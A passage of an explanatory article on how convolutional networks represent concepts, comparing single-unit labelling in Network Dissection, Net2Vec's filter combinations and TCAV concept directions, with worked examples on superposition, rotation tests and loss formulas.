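# How convolutional networks code concepts: single units, Net2Vec's filter combinations and TCAV's concept directions

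## What does it mean for one unit, or several, to code a concept?

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to recognise images from examples. Its designers choose an architecture and supply labelled photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs fit the labels. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, say these networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a different architecture, have since become dominant.

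The network computes a long series of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the final answer, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Some of these numbers rise and fall with things that people have words for, such as stripes, wheels or dogs. One component might code for stripes by itself, or the concept might exist only as a pattern across many components, none of which means much alone.

*Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, scores each unit separately by how closely the image regions that activate it most match human-drawn outlines of a concept. *Net2Vec* (2018), by Fong and Vedaldi, learns a weight for every unit in a layer so that the weighted sum marks out the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, introduces TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which trains a classifier to tell images of a concept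 from other images. It then takes a direction from that classifier and measures how the network's score for a class changes along that direction.

### Units, activation maps and activation space

The lecture by Li and colleagues explains a convolutional layer with a small example. A 32 × 32 colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A filter is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products and a constant (the bias). The resulting number tends to be large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The layer then slides the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A 5 × 5 filter fits into a 32 × 32 image at 28 positions across and 28 down, so the result is a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called the filter's activation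 map.

Six filters give six maps. The next layer takes all six as its input, so each of its filters is a block of 5 × 5 × 6 weights and can combine the patterns that the earlier filters detected. Between the layers, an activation function, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. First-layer filters often learn to detect edges and colour contrasts, while filters in deeper layers tend to detect larger structures such as eyes and letters.

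A *unit* is one output channel of a convolutional layer. It produces one number, its activation, at each position of the image. Fong and Vedaldi call it a "filter". AlexNet, the 2012 network used in much of the early work, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer.

At any one position, the six units in the example give six numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a six-dimensional space called the layer's *activation space*. Kim and colleagues use a larger version. They flatten the whole layer into a list of width × height × channels numbers, which here gives 28 × 28 × 6 = 4,704 coordinates, with 784 for each unit, one per position. The smaller space, with one coordinate per unit, is enough to explain the geometry.

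An *axis* of this space is the direction in which one unit's activation changes while all others stay fixed. Written as a list of numbers, it has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, such as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). A *direction* is any vector, and most directions combine many units.

A space has infinitely many directions, and in some representations the axes are no more special than the rest. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Multiplying the embeddings by an invertible matrix, and undoing that change in the next set of weights, gives an equivalent model with entirely different axes. A ReLU prevents this because it works on each coordinate separately. For example, it turns the point (3, −3) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, to about (4.24, 0),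 the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back returns (3, −3). The result therefore depends on where the axes are. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. They note that this encourages features to line up with single units, but that often the features don't.

### A linear classifier and its normal

Net2Vec and TCAV both find their directions with a linear classifier, which sorts points into two groups. As MIT's *Linear classifiers* (2019) defines it, the classifier multiplies each of a point's coordinates by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and puts the point in the positive group if the total is above zero.

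Suppose a layer has just two units, with activations a and b, and a classifier for "striped" has learned this score:

s = 3a + 4b − 10

An image with activations (2, 3) scores 6 + 12 − 10 = 8, so the classifier calls it striped. An image with activations (2, 0.5) scores 6 + 2 − 10 = −2, so the classifier calls it not striped. The boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. It is a line with two units, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more.

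The weight vector (3, 4) is *normal* to that boundary, meaning at right angles to it. For example, (2, 1) and (0, 2.5) are both on the boundary, and the step from the first to the second is (−2, 1.5), whose dot product with the weights is −6 + 6 = 0. The same holds for any two boundary points, because both score zero and so the step between them doesn't change the score. Chugg and Jenkins (2023), in *Hyperplane Geometry in Machine Learning*, add a second reason that the weight vector is normal to the boundary, and this one matters more for TCAV. The weight vector is the gradient of the score, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Scaled to length one, the normal is (0.6, 0.8). A step of length one in that direction raises the score by 5, compared with 3 along the first axis and 4 along the second.

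A classifier that uses only one unit is a special case. Its weight vector has one non-zero entry, so its normal lies along an axis. Fong and Vedaldi treat the single filter this way. In geometric terms, the dispute about concepts is whether the normal for "striped" lies along one axis or has components along several. A normal with components along several axes doesn't necessarily mean that the concept needs several units. If the second unit duplicated the first, training might well spread the weight over both, although either would be enough.

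### Coloured shapes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. For concepts in a network layer, a local representation is a *single-unit code* and a distributed representation is a *distributed code*.

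In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate the range of possible codes. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, retells his examples with units that are either on or off. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen combinations.

| Code | Units in total | To detect "red circle" | To detect "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per coloured shape (local) | 16 | 1 unit | 4 units, one for each red shape |
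| One unit per colour and one per shape (semi-local) | 8 | 2 units | 1 unit |
| An arbitrary on-off pattern per coloured shape (dense) | 4 | all 4 units | in general, no weighted sum will do |

The number of units needed to detect a concept depends on what each unit represents. If a network has a unit for each colour and each shape, "red" needs one unit and "red circle" needs two. If it has a unit for each coloured shape, "red circle" needs one unit and "red" needs several. Whether a network uses one unit or many therefore depends on the concept, so the choice of concepts to test partly determines the result.

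A linear classifier trained to read a concept from a network's units is called a linear probe. A probe trained on the local code's sixteen units can detect "red" perfectly by putting equal weight on the four red units. Yet Olah argues that it would be odd to say this code has a "red" feature, since nothing in it represents redness apart from the particular red things. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the units, but not whether the network itself represents the concept as a single feature.

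The local code can do things the semi-local one can't, even though it looks wasteful. A later unit that takes its input from the local code can fire for black circles and white triangles while staying silent for black triangles and white circles. No weighted sum of separate colour and shape units can do this. The scores for black circles and white triangles have the same total as the scores for black triangles and white circles (black + white + circle + triangle), so the first two can't both exceed a threshold that the other two both miss.

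### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that Thorpe's codes, which appear to lie on one scale from local to distributed, mix two different strategies. In *composition*, independently meaningful features combine to describe an object, as "red" and "circle" do in the semi-local code. Several units represent the object, but each unit still has a plain meaning. In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has units, so the features have to share units.

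The strategies compete for the same joint states, of which m on-off units have 2^m. A code needs 2^n states if its n features can occur in every possible combination, so n can't exceed m. If the features never occur together, each state can stand for a different one, so four units can represent sixteen coloured shapes. Images fall between these extremes because most things are absent from most pictures. Thorpe's fourth code, the semi-distributed one, takes advantage of this. It represents green by turning on units A and B, square by turning on D and E, and a green square by turning on all four. Colour and shape still compose, but the colours share units with one another, and so do the shapes.

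With graded activations, superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not quite at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and lost the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two features opposite. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative bias can suppress the small positive ones. The number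 of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Superposition implies *polysemantic* units, which respond to several unrelated patterns, because a layer with more features than units has to make some units share. But polysemantic units don't imply superposition. If each feature has its own unit and the code is then rotated, every unit responds to a mixture of features, although the layer holds no more features. Olah sets this case aside as trivial, and geometrically it is, but it looks just like superposition to someone inspecting units one at a time.

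Fong and Vedaldi use a counting argument to support distributed codes. A layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts a network may need (256 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, against the 1,197 in the label collection they use), so at least some concepts must rely on combinations of units. That seems right, but it doesn't show which kind of combination is involved, since composition alone lets eight units, four for colours and four for shapes, represent sixteen coloured shapes.

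The word "superposition" also has an older meaning, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) takes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In this sense, the activity for "an elephant and a pink ball" is the sum of the activities for each, which can be true with or without a shortage of units.

### Sufficiency, exclusivity and use

The commentary *Local versus distributed* (2005) argued that the terms "local" and "distributed" describe coding strategies poorly and are easy to misread. "This unit codes dogs" is also easy to misread, because it can mean that the unit alone is enough to detect dogs (*sufficiency*), that the unit serves no other concept (*exclusivity*), or that the network's classification of dogs depends on the unit (*use*).

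Fong and Vedaldi ask separately whether a filter encodes a concept fully and whether it does so exclusively. Sufficiency is a matter of degree. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) measures it in language models with probes that use at most k neurons. Setting k to 1 tests a single neuron, and raising k shows how much the others add. The rates of false negatives and false positives also help show what a neuron responds to. A neuron that misses many French passages but rarely fires on anything else may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns. One that fires on all the French passages and on much other text may be polysemantic, or may respond to something broader.

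Either property can occur without the other. The "red circle" unit of the local code responds only to red circles, so it misses every red square and is a poor detector of "red". Conversely, a unit might reach 10 on dogs, 2 on carpets and 0 elsewhere. A threshold of 5 would pick out the dogs without error, yet the next layer may also use the weaker response as evidence of carpet. Exclusivity is harder to establish because it is a claim about every other concept, and an experimenter can check only the labelled ones.

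Showing that a network uses a unit or direction requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose a class score is 2a + 0b, where a and b are the activations of two units, and the second unit tracks stripes perfectly. That unit is sufficient for stripes, and possibly exclusive to them, but changing it would not change the score. Comparing activations with labels cannot reveal this. The test is to change the activations and measure the effect on the output, either with a tiny step, as in the derivative that Kim and colleagues compute, or by *ablation*, which means switching a unit off or removing a direction.

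These interventions can also mislead. Suppose the output is a + b, capped at 1, and both units equal 1 whenever stripes are present. Changing either unit slightly, or switching one off, leaves the output at 1, but switching off both reduces it to zero.

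## What is the case for reading concepts off single units?

Labelling single units makes sense only if a unit is a better place to look for a concept than an arbitrary direction in activation space. An early and influential experiment by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, suggested that it isn't. They chose a vector in a layer's activation space and searched held-out images for those whose activations had the largest dot product with it. A vector along an axis picks out the images that activate one unit most strongly, while a random vector picks out those that score highest on an arbitrary mixture of all the units.

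Szegedy and colleagues first tried this on a convolutional network trained to read handwritten digits. The top digits for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and the top digits for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the top photographs for a random direction seemed to belong together, as did those for a single unit. They concluded that single units were no better than random directions for studying a layer, and that the semantic information lay in the layer's activation space as a whole.

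However, they looked at about ten images per direction and judged whether these had something in common, without using a score. People are good at finding something in common among ten pictures, and the ten highest-scoring images are weak evidence of how a direction behaves on thousands of others.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Bau and colleagues replaced this judgement with a measurement. They first merged five existing image collections into Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset. It covers 1,197 concepts: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words count in more than one category.) Most labels mark the exact pixels, while texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the front leg of a black cat counts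 as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The procedure for a unit k then runs as follows.

1. Pass every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all those positions. Each unit gets its own threshold, so it doesn't matter whether its activations are large or small in general.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in values by interpolation, and mark the pixels where the result reaches T. These pixels form the unit's mask, M.
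4. Compare the mask with the labelled region L for a concept c, using the intersection over union (IoU). With both sums running over the images, IoU(k, c) = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. The sums include only images that have labels of the same category as c, because an image with only texture labels can't show whether a unit finds dogs.
5. Call the unit a detector for c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

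A layer's score is its number of *unique detectors*, meaning how many different concepts are detected by at least one of its units. If ten units all detect dogs, they add one to the score.

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a concept covers 2% of all pixels and the unit's mask covers 0.5%, then at the cut-off about 19% of the mask lies on the concept, and the mask covers about 5% of the concept's area. This is ten times better than a randomly placed mask, which would score about 0.004, but the unit would still be a poor detector of the concept. The score is low partly because the fixed activation threshold keeps the mask small. Even if the whole mask lay on the concept, the IoU in this example would be only 0.5/2 = 0.25, and with a mask of this size, a concept that covered more than 12.5% of the pixels could never reach 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other IoU cut-offs change the number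 of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

The best units score well above the minimum. In ResNet-152, a much deeper network than AlexNet, one unit scored 0.293 for trains and another 0.216 for dogs. But the best house unit in VGG-16, another successor to AlexNet, scored only 0.070. A unit with a high score for one concept can also respond to others. In GoogLeNet, a unit that scored 0.152 for dogs also responded to horses, and one that scored 0.144 for aeroplanes also responded to white ellipsoids. The count of unique detectors ignores these other responses because it uses only each unit's top label.

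### Do people agree with the labels?

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same project, used human descriptions of AlexNet's units as a baseline. People had written these short descriptions in an earlier study, after looking at the image patches that activated each unit most. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk first confirmed which units had a valid description, and in the last convolutional layer 194 of the 256 did. The raters then saw fifteen images per unit, with the strongly activating patches highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing whether a person or the program had supplied it.

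For the last layer, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels. The accepted automatic labels cover roughly 138 units, a little over half the layer. Raters accepted 86% of the last layer's scene labels but only 39% of its texture labels. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels. Some disagreements were as much about wording as substance. For example, the program matched one unit to "chequered", where people had written "windows".

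These results are impressive because nobody taught the network most of these concepts. Its training labels were names of scenes, such as "kitchen" or "coast", yet it developed a unit for lamps and another for stairways.

### Rotating the layer

Szegedy's result suggests that units may match concepts only because they are directions in activation space and most directions match some concept. If so, rotating the axes would change which concepts appear but not how many. If training instead aligns concepts with units, rotation should eliminate many of the matches.

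Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They rotated the 256-dimensional space at random, which turned the units into 256 mixtures at right angles to one another. The labelling procedure found 80% fewer unique detectors among these mixtures. They also tried partial rotations towards the same axes, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet's photographs of objects. Both networks lost many of their detectors, and the scene network lost more, though it had also started with more.

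A rotation loses no information, since the next layer's weights can undo it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this with an AlexNet that had an accuracy of 50.3%. They froze everything up to the last pooling step (which shrinks the activation maps) and retrained the three layers above it from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. Two networks can therefore classify equally well even though one has far fewer units that match a concept.

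Random directions looked meaningful in 2013 because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images for each one. Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction whose top images consistently showed heads, yet its IoU for "head" over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Suppose a direction gives weight 0.8 to a unit that reaches 10 on dogs and weight 0.6 to a unit that reaches 7 on wheels. The clearest dogs score 8 and the clearest wheels 4.2, so the top ten images will all be dogs. Further down the list, less clear dogs mix with wheels, and a mask with a lower threshold includes both.

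### Batch normalisation and width

The number of detectors also depends on the network's design and training. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different random starting weights and got similar numbers each time. When they added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, the number of detectors fell considerably, though accuracy barely changed (50.5% against about 50.0%). They guessed that the rescaling helps the network rotate its axes as it learns, which may be right, but they didn't test it. Detectors can still form with batch normalisation, since ResNet-152 uses it throughout and had more unique detectors than any other network they tested, though it also has many more units.

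Bau and colleagues' experiment on width bears on the argument that a layer has too few units for each concept to have its own. They tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers above it with an average over positions. The new network had many more unique detectors and almost the same accuracy. This would be expected if a shortage of units had forced concepts to share, although the change to the upper layers may have contributed. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more concepts. Either AlexNet couldn't separate any more, or more wouldn't have helped it classify scenes.

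The training task also affects which concepts units detect. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour units, which makes sense because its input had no colour. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a follow-up in which Bau, Zhu and colleagues also switch units off, reports many interpretable units in newer networks, including some trained without labels.

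### Why a ReLU favours the axes

None of this explains why training should favor axes over other directions. The usual explanation is the ReLU, because its effect depends on where the axes are. Brown, Vyas and Bansal tested how much this matters in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023). They took a small convolutional network that classified the tiny CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to a layer before its ReLU, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. They did the same to each layer in turn. The later layers couldn't compensate for the rotations. Once several layers had been rotated, the error was about as high as if those layers had never been trained.

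This differs from the retraining result for AlexNet, where a rotation did almost no harm, because the rotation came at a different point. Zhou and colleagues rotated activations after the ReLU and fed them into a weighted sum, whose weights can compensate for any rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated before the ReLU, so it cut off the negative part of each mixture of units instead of the negative part of each unit, and no later weights could restore what it removed.

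A more direct test changes the activation function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes networks with activation functions designed to single out directions other than the units' axes. After training, activations clustered around the new directions and not around the axes. If the axes were special for some other reason, such as the way the weights are stored, the clusters should still have formed around the axes.

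Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that a ReLU can force two networks to have matching units. Suppose that in each of two successive layers, network B's activations before the ReLU are a linear transformation of network A's, plus a constant. A ReLU's output has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1, so each of A's units puts a kink into the next layer at the inputs where its activation crosses zero. A linear transformation can't remove a kink, so B's next layer must have kinks at the same inputs, and these can only come from B's own units crossing zero. Each unit in A must therefore cross zero at the same inputs as some unit in B, and because the layers are linearly related, one unit must be a multiple of the other.

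The argument applies only to units that the network uses, meaning those that cross zero on the task's data and are given some weight by the next layer. If every network of that design needs at least m such units to solve the task, then at least m of A's units have a match. For example, if a layer has 256 units and the task needs 192, at least three quarters of the layer's units have a match. Harder tasks raise this minimum. Real networks never fit the assumption exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions.

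### Do separately trained networks share axes?

If the theory is roughly right, networks trained from different starting points should develop similar units. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that Network Dissection tests a different claim. An axis can recur across networks without matching anything people have a word for.

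Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, paired units across ResNets and VGGs of the same design but with different starting weights, and measured how strongly the paired units correlated. In VGG-19, the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 across layers, and from 0.17 to 0.56 after one of the two networks was randomly rotated. Rotation lowered the match in almost every layer, though in one layer of ResNet-50 the difference was under 3%. The match was weakest in the deeper layers, where most object detectors are.

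Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brains. They found axes that were consistent across people, across networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, such as fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. These findings make it harder to dismiss labelled units as a quirk of AlexNet or of Broden's vocabulary.

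There is counter-evidence from Brown and colleagues, who also matched units between separately trained networks. The correlation stayed far from perfect even when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. This is compatible with Kapoor's result, because units can match poorly and still match better than they would after a rotation. But Brown and colleagues also found that, for all but the narrowest networks, two *untrained* networks matched better than two trained ones, while Kapoor and colleagues found the reverse. The two groups used different networks, data and measures of correlation, any of which might explain the disagreement.

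It is also unclear whether hard tasks produce shared axes. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all of the eventual similarity between networks appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. They attribute the similarity to the images and the architecture rather than to the final solution of the task. On the other hand, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching a reference network's axes and others for departing from them. At every layer, the networks that matched the reference classified more accurately. But their measure of similarity depends on the overall arrangement of the activations as well as on single units, so networks pushed away from the reference may have lost accuracy because they had to avoid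 a good solution altogether, whatever its axes.

### Random directions are weak competition

The rotation test is good evidence that units match concepts better than random directions do, but much weaker evidence that one unit is enough for a concept. In 256 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06. If the true direction for "dog" had equal weights on four units and zero on the rest, each of those four would have a cosine of 1/√4 = 0.5 with it, while the best of 256 randomly rotated axes would typically reach only about 0.18. Each of the four units would therefore match "dog" much better than any rotated axis, even though the concept is spread over all four.

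With equal weights on k units the cosine is 1/√k, so single units would keep their advantage until the concept was spread over about thirty units. Cosines don't translate directly into IoU, but the same reasoning applies. Losing 80% of the detectors is therefore strong evidence against concepts being spread thinly over the whole layer, but almost no evidence about whether a typical concept uses one unit or five. The number of unique detectors doesn't resolve this either, because it doesn't measure how the network handles the concepts that no unit detects.

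Bau and colleagues expected representations to be partly distributed, and noted earlier evidence that a concept often aligns with a combination of units. They wanted to measure how well single units match concepts, and they compared the result with chance.

De Varda and colleagues ran a tougher test on twelve language models, comparing the models' own axes with the best rotation as well as with random ones. They used activations that pass from layer to layer without a ReLU or similar function acting on each unit, and matched single units to sixteen sets of linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The models' own axes did slightly better than random ones, but an optimised rotation did far better than either, and the same rotation worked for all sixteen sets. Citing the published version of Khosla's study, they add that the axes of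 vision networks come much closer to the optimum, which favours single units in convolutional networks. However, Khosla's study compares networks with other networks and with brains, and a rotation must keep all its directions at right angles. Net2Vec avoids both restrictions by learning a separate combination of units for each labelled concept and comparing it with the best single unit.

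## How does Net2Vec turn a concept into filter weights?

Fong and Vedaldi start by arguing that a layer has too few filters for every concept to have its own. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 filters, so at least 426 of the 682 Broden concepts whose regions people have outlined would have no filter of their own.

The argument depends on the network being able to tell all 682 concepts apart. AlexNet was trained to sort ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 classes, and that task may not have required some of Broden's concepts, such as bullrings and weighbridges. The argument also doesn't show how many filters a typical concept takes. It would hold even if 200 concepts had a filter each and only the others relied on combinations. Finding out requires a measurement for each concept, which Net2Vec provides.

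Net2Vec leaves the trained network unchanged. Fong and Vedaldi run Broden's images through the network, record one layer's activations after the ReLU, and train a small linear model to recognise a concept from them. The model has one weight per filter, and these weights form the concept vector. They train separate models for segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to the concept) and classification (deciding whether the concept is anywhere in the image), so a concept with outlined regions gets two vectors.

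### Segmentation

Each filter k has a threshold Tₖ, as in Network Dissection, which it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Let bₖ(p) be 1 if filter k exceeds its threshold at position p, and 0 if it doesn't. The model passes the weighted sum of these ones and zeros through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

M(p) = σ(w₁b₁(p) + w₂b₂(p) + … + w_K b_K(p)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

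A position is in the mask if M(p) is above ½, which happens exactly when the sum is above zero. The weights are the same at every position, so *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of such methods, describes the model as a 1 × 1 convolution. This is a filter that covers a single position of the activation maps. AlexNet's last layer has only 13 × 13 positions, so the result needs enlarging, as in Network Dissection.

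Suppose "dog" has weights 1.2, 0.7 and −1.5 on three filters, which respond to fur, muzzles and hooves. Where only the fur and muzzle filters fire, the weights sum to 1.9, the sigmoid gives 0.87, and the pixel is in the mask. Where only the fur and hoof filters fire, the sum is −0.3, the sigmoid gives 0.43, and the pixel is left out. The fur filter alone couldn't separate these cases, because it fires in both. Where all three fire, the sum is 0.4 and the pixel is in the mask, because the fur and muzzle weights together outweigh the hoof weight.

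The formula has no bias term, so where no filter fires, the sum is zero and M is exactly ½, the cut-off. This will happen often, because with 256 filters that each fire at 0.5% of positions, an average of only 1.28 fire at any one position. An implementation should therefore require M to be strictly above ½, or the mask will include all these empty positions.

A single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0 (a one-hot vector). The sum is then 1 where that filter fires and 0 elsewhere, so at the layer's own resolution the mask is identical to the filter's own. Enlarging the mask can make the two differ. Every interpolated sum between a position with value 1 and a neighbour with value 0 is above zero, so the weighted model's mask extends all the way to the neighbour. If the single-filter map is instead cut at ½ after enlargement, its mask stops about halfway.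 An isolated active position would then cover several times as much area in the weighted model's mask, which could change the IoU even though the filter is the same.

*Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021), which builds on Net2Vec, points out a related problem. Net2Vec enlarges the map before applying the sigmoid, which gives pixels along the edge of the predicted mask too much influence on training, so the later method applies the sigmoid first.

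### The segmentation loss

Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss, a measure of error. Most concepts cover a small part of the image, so a model that marked nothing would be right about most pixels. Fong and Vedaldi compensate with a factor α, which is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If a concept covers 5% of the image on average, α is 0.95, so each concept pixel counts 0.95 and every other pixel 0.05. This gives the two groups equal total weight.

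They call the loss a per-pixel binary cross-entropy, but the formula they print is something else. If L is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere, the two versions for one pixel are:

- as printed: −(αLM + (1 − α)(1 − L)(1 − M))
- as a cross-entropy: −(αL log M + (1 − α)(1 − L) log(1 − M))

The conference version by Fong and Vedaldi has the same formula, again without logarithms and with a closing bracket missing. The formula for α also adds up the concept's sizes over the training images without dividing by the number of images, although the text describes a mean. In *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, Fong and Vedaldi include logarithms in the classification loss but omit the minus sign. Given this many errors, the missing logarithms may well be a misprint, but the printed formula would also work as a loss.

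The choice of loss affects the learned weights. Suppose a pixel belongs to a dog but the model gives it M = 0.01. A small increase in the weighted sum lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.99α, but lowers the printed loss at a rate of only 0.0099α. Training with the printed loss thus does little to correct the pixels the model gets most wrong.

Later researchers have read the formula both ways. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the version without logarithms, calls it "pseudo-BCE" (BCE is binary cross-entropy), and notes that this version loses convexity, the property that rules out false minima where training can get stuck. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* treats the formula as a balanced cross-entropy and uses it only as a small addition to the Dice loss, which directly measures the overlap between two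 masks. Concept vectors from different implementations of Net2Vec are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Classification

For classification, the model uses each filter's average activation over the whole image, āₖ, without a threshold, and adds a bias b:

f = σ(b + w₁ā₁ + w₂ā₂ + … + w_K ā_K)

The output f is the estimated probability that the image contains the concept. Averaging discards the location and weakens the signal from small objects. For example, a filter that reaches 10 at four of the 169 positions and 0 at the rest averages only 0.24.

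| | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 682 | 1,189 |
| Training images | Only those that contain the concept | Those with and without it, sampled equally often |
| Input from each filter | 1 or 0 at each position | Average activation over the image |
| Bias | No | Yes |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.1, then 0.01 after epoch 15 |
| Score on held-out images | IoU | Accuracy, with equal numbers of both kinds |

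Classification covers more concepts because it can include scenes and textures, which have no outlines. Net2Vec excludes eight scenes because they have no held-out images. It learns the weights for both tasks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them slightly after each batch of 64 images. Training uses a momentum of 0.9 and runs for 30 epochs, or passes through the training images.

Net2Vec learns the segmentation vector for "dog" only from images that contain dogs. Fong and Vedaldi also compute the IoU only on images that contain the concept, whereas Network Dissection includes every image with labels of the same category. The two methods' scores are therefore not directly comparable. If a filter responds to wheels as well as dogs, its Net2Vec score for "dog" drops only a little, because few pictures of dogs contain wheels. Similarly, a segmentation vector that scores well for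 "dog" may still mark many pixels in images without dogs.

### Choosing a subset of filters

To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi first train a model on all of a layer's filters. They then keep only the F filters whose weights have the largest absolute values and train new weights for them, along with a new bias for classification. F ranges from 1 to 128 in AlexNet's last three layers for classification, and from 1 to 224 in the last layer only for segmentation.

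The retraining is necessary because each weight depends on the other filters. In the dog example, the weight of 1.2 on the fur filter works partly because the hoof filter can cancel it. If F is 2, the procedure keeps filters 1 and 3 and retrains their weights, initially 1.2 and −1.5, to work without the muzzle filter.

If F is 1, Net2Vec keeps only filter 3, the hoof detector, whose weight for "dog" is the largest in absolute value but negative. A classifier can still make some use of this filter, because its bias allows low activations to mean "dog". A segmentation model has no bias, so its mask is empty if the weight is negative and marks hooves if the weight is positive. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that in a few cases the top filter by weight differs from the best single filter by IoU, which is one reason their scores for F = 1 don't match their single-filter scores.

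For classification, ranking by weight also favours filters with small activations, unless all the filters are on a common scale. A filter whose activations are ten times as large as another's needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. For segmentation, the thresholds provide a common scale, because every filter contributes either 0 or 1. So the filters the procedure keeps aren't necessarily the best F, and a better choice might reach the same accuracy with fewer filters.

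Fong and Vedaldi also estimate each filter's contribution to a concept by dividing its absolute weight by the sum of all the absolute weights. In the dog example, this gives 35% for fur, 21% for muzzles and 44% for hooves. To support this, they compared the segmentation weights, with negative ones set to zero, to the IoU of each filter by itself. In the last layer, the two had a statistically significant correlation for 82% of concepts. But with 256 filters, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough for significance at the level they used, so for some of these concepts the weights may be only weakly related to how well each filter does alone.

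### Nearest neighbours

Because every concept vector for a layer has one coordinate per filter, vectors for different concepts can be compared in the way that linguists compare word embeddings. Fong and Vedaldi scale each vector to length one and take the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For AlexNet's last layer, the nearest neighbours of three concepts are:

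| Concept | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73, ear 0.72, tail 0.72 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52, nose 0.47, torso 0.44 |
| house | building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56, bandstand 0.54, watchtower 0.52 | path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54, chimney 0.53, earth 0.52 |
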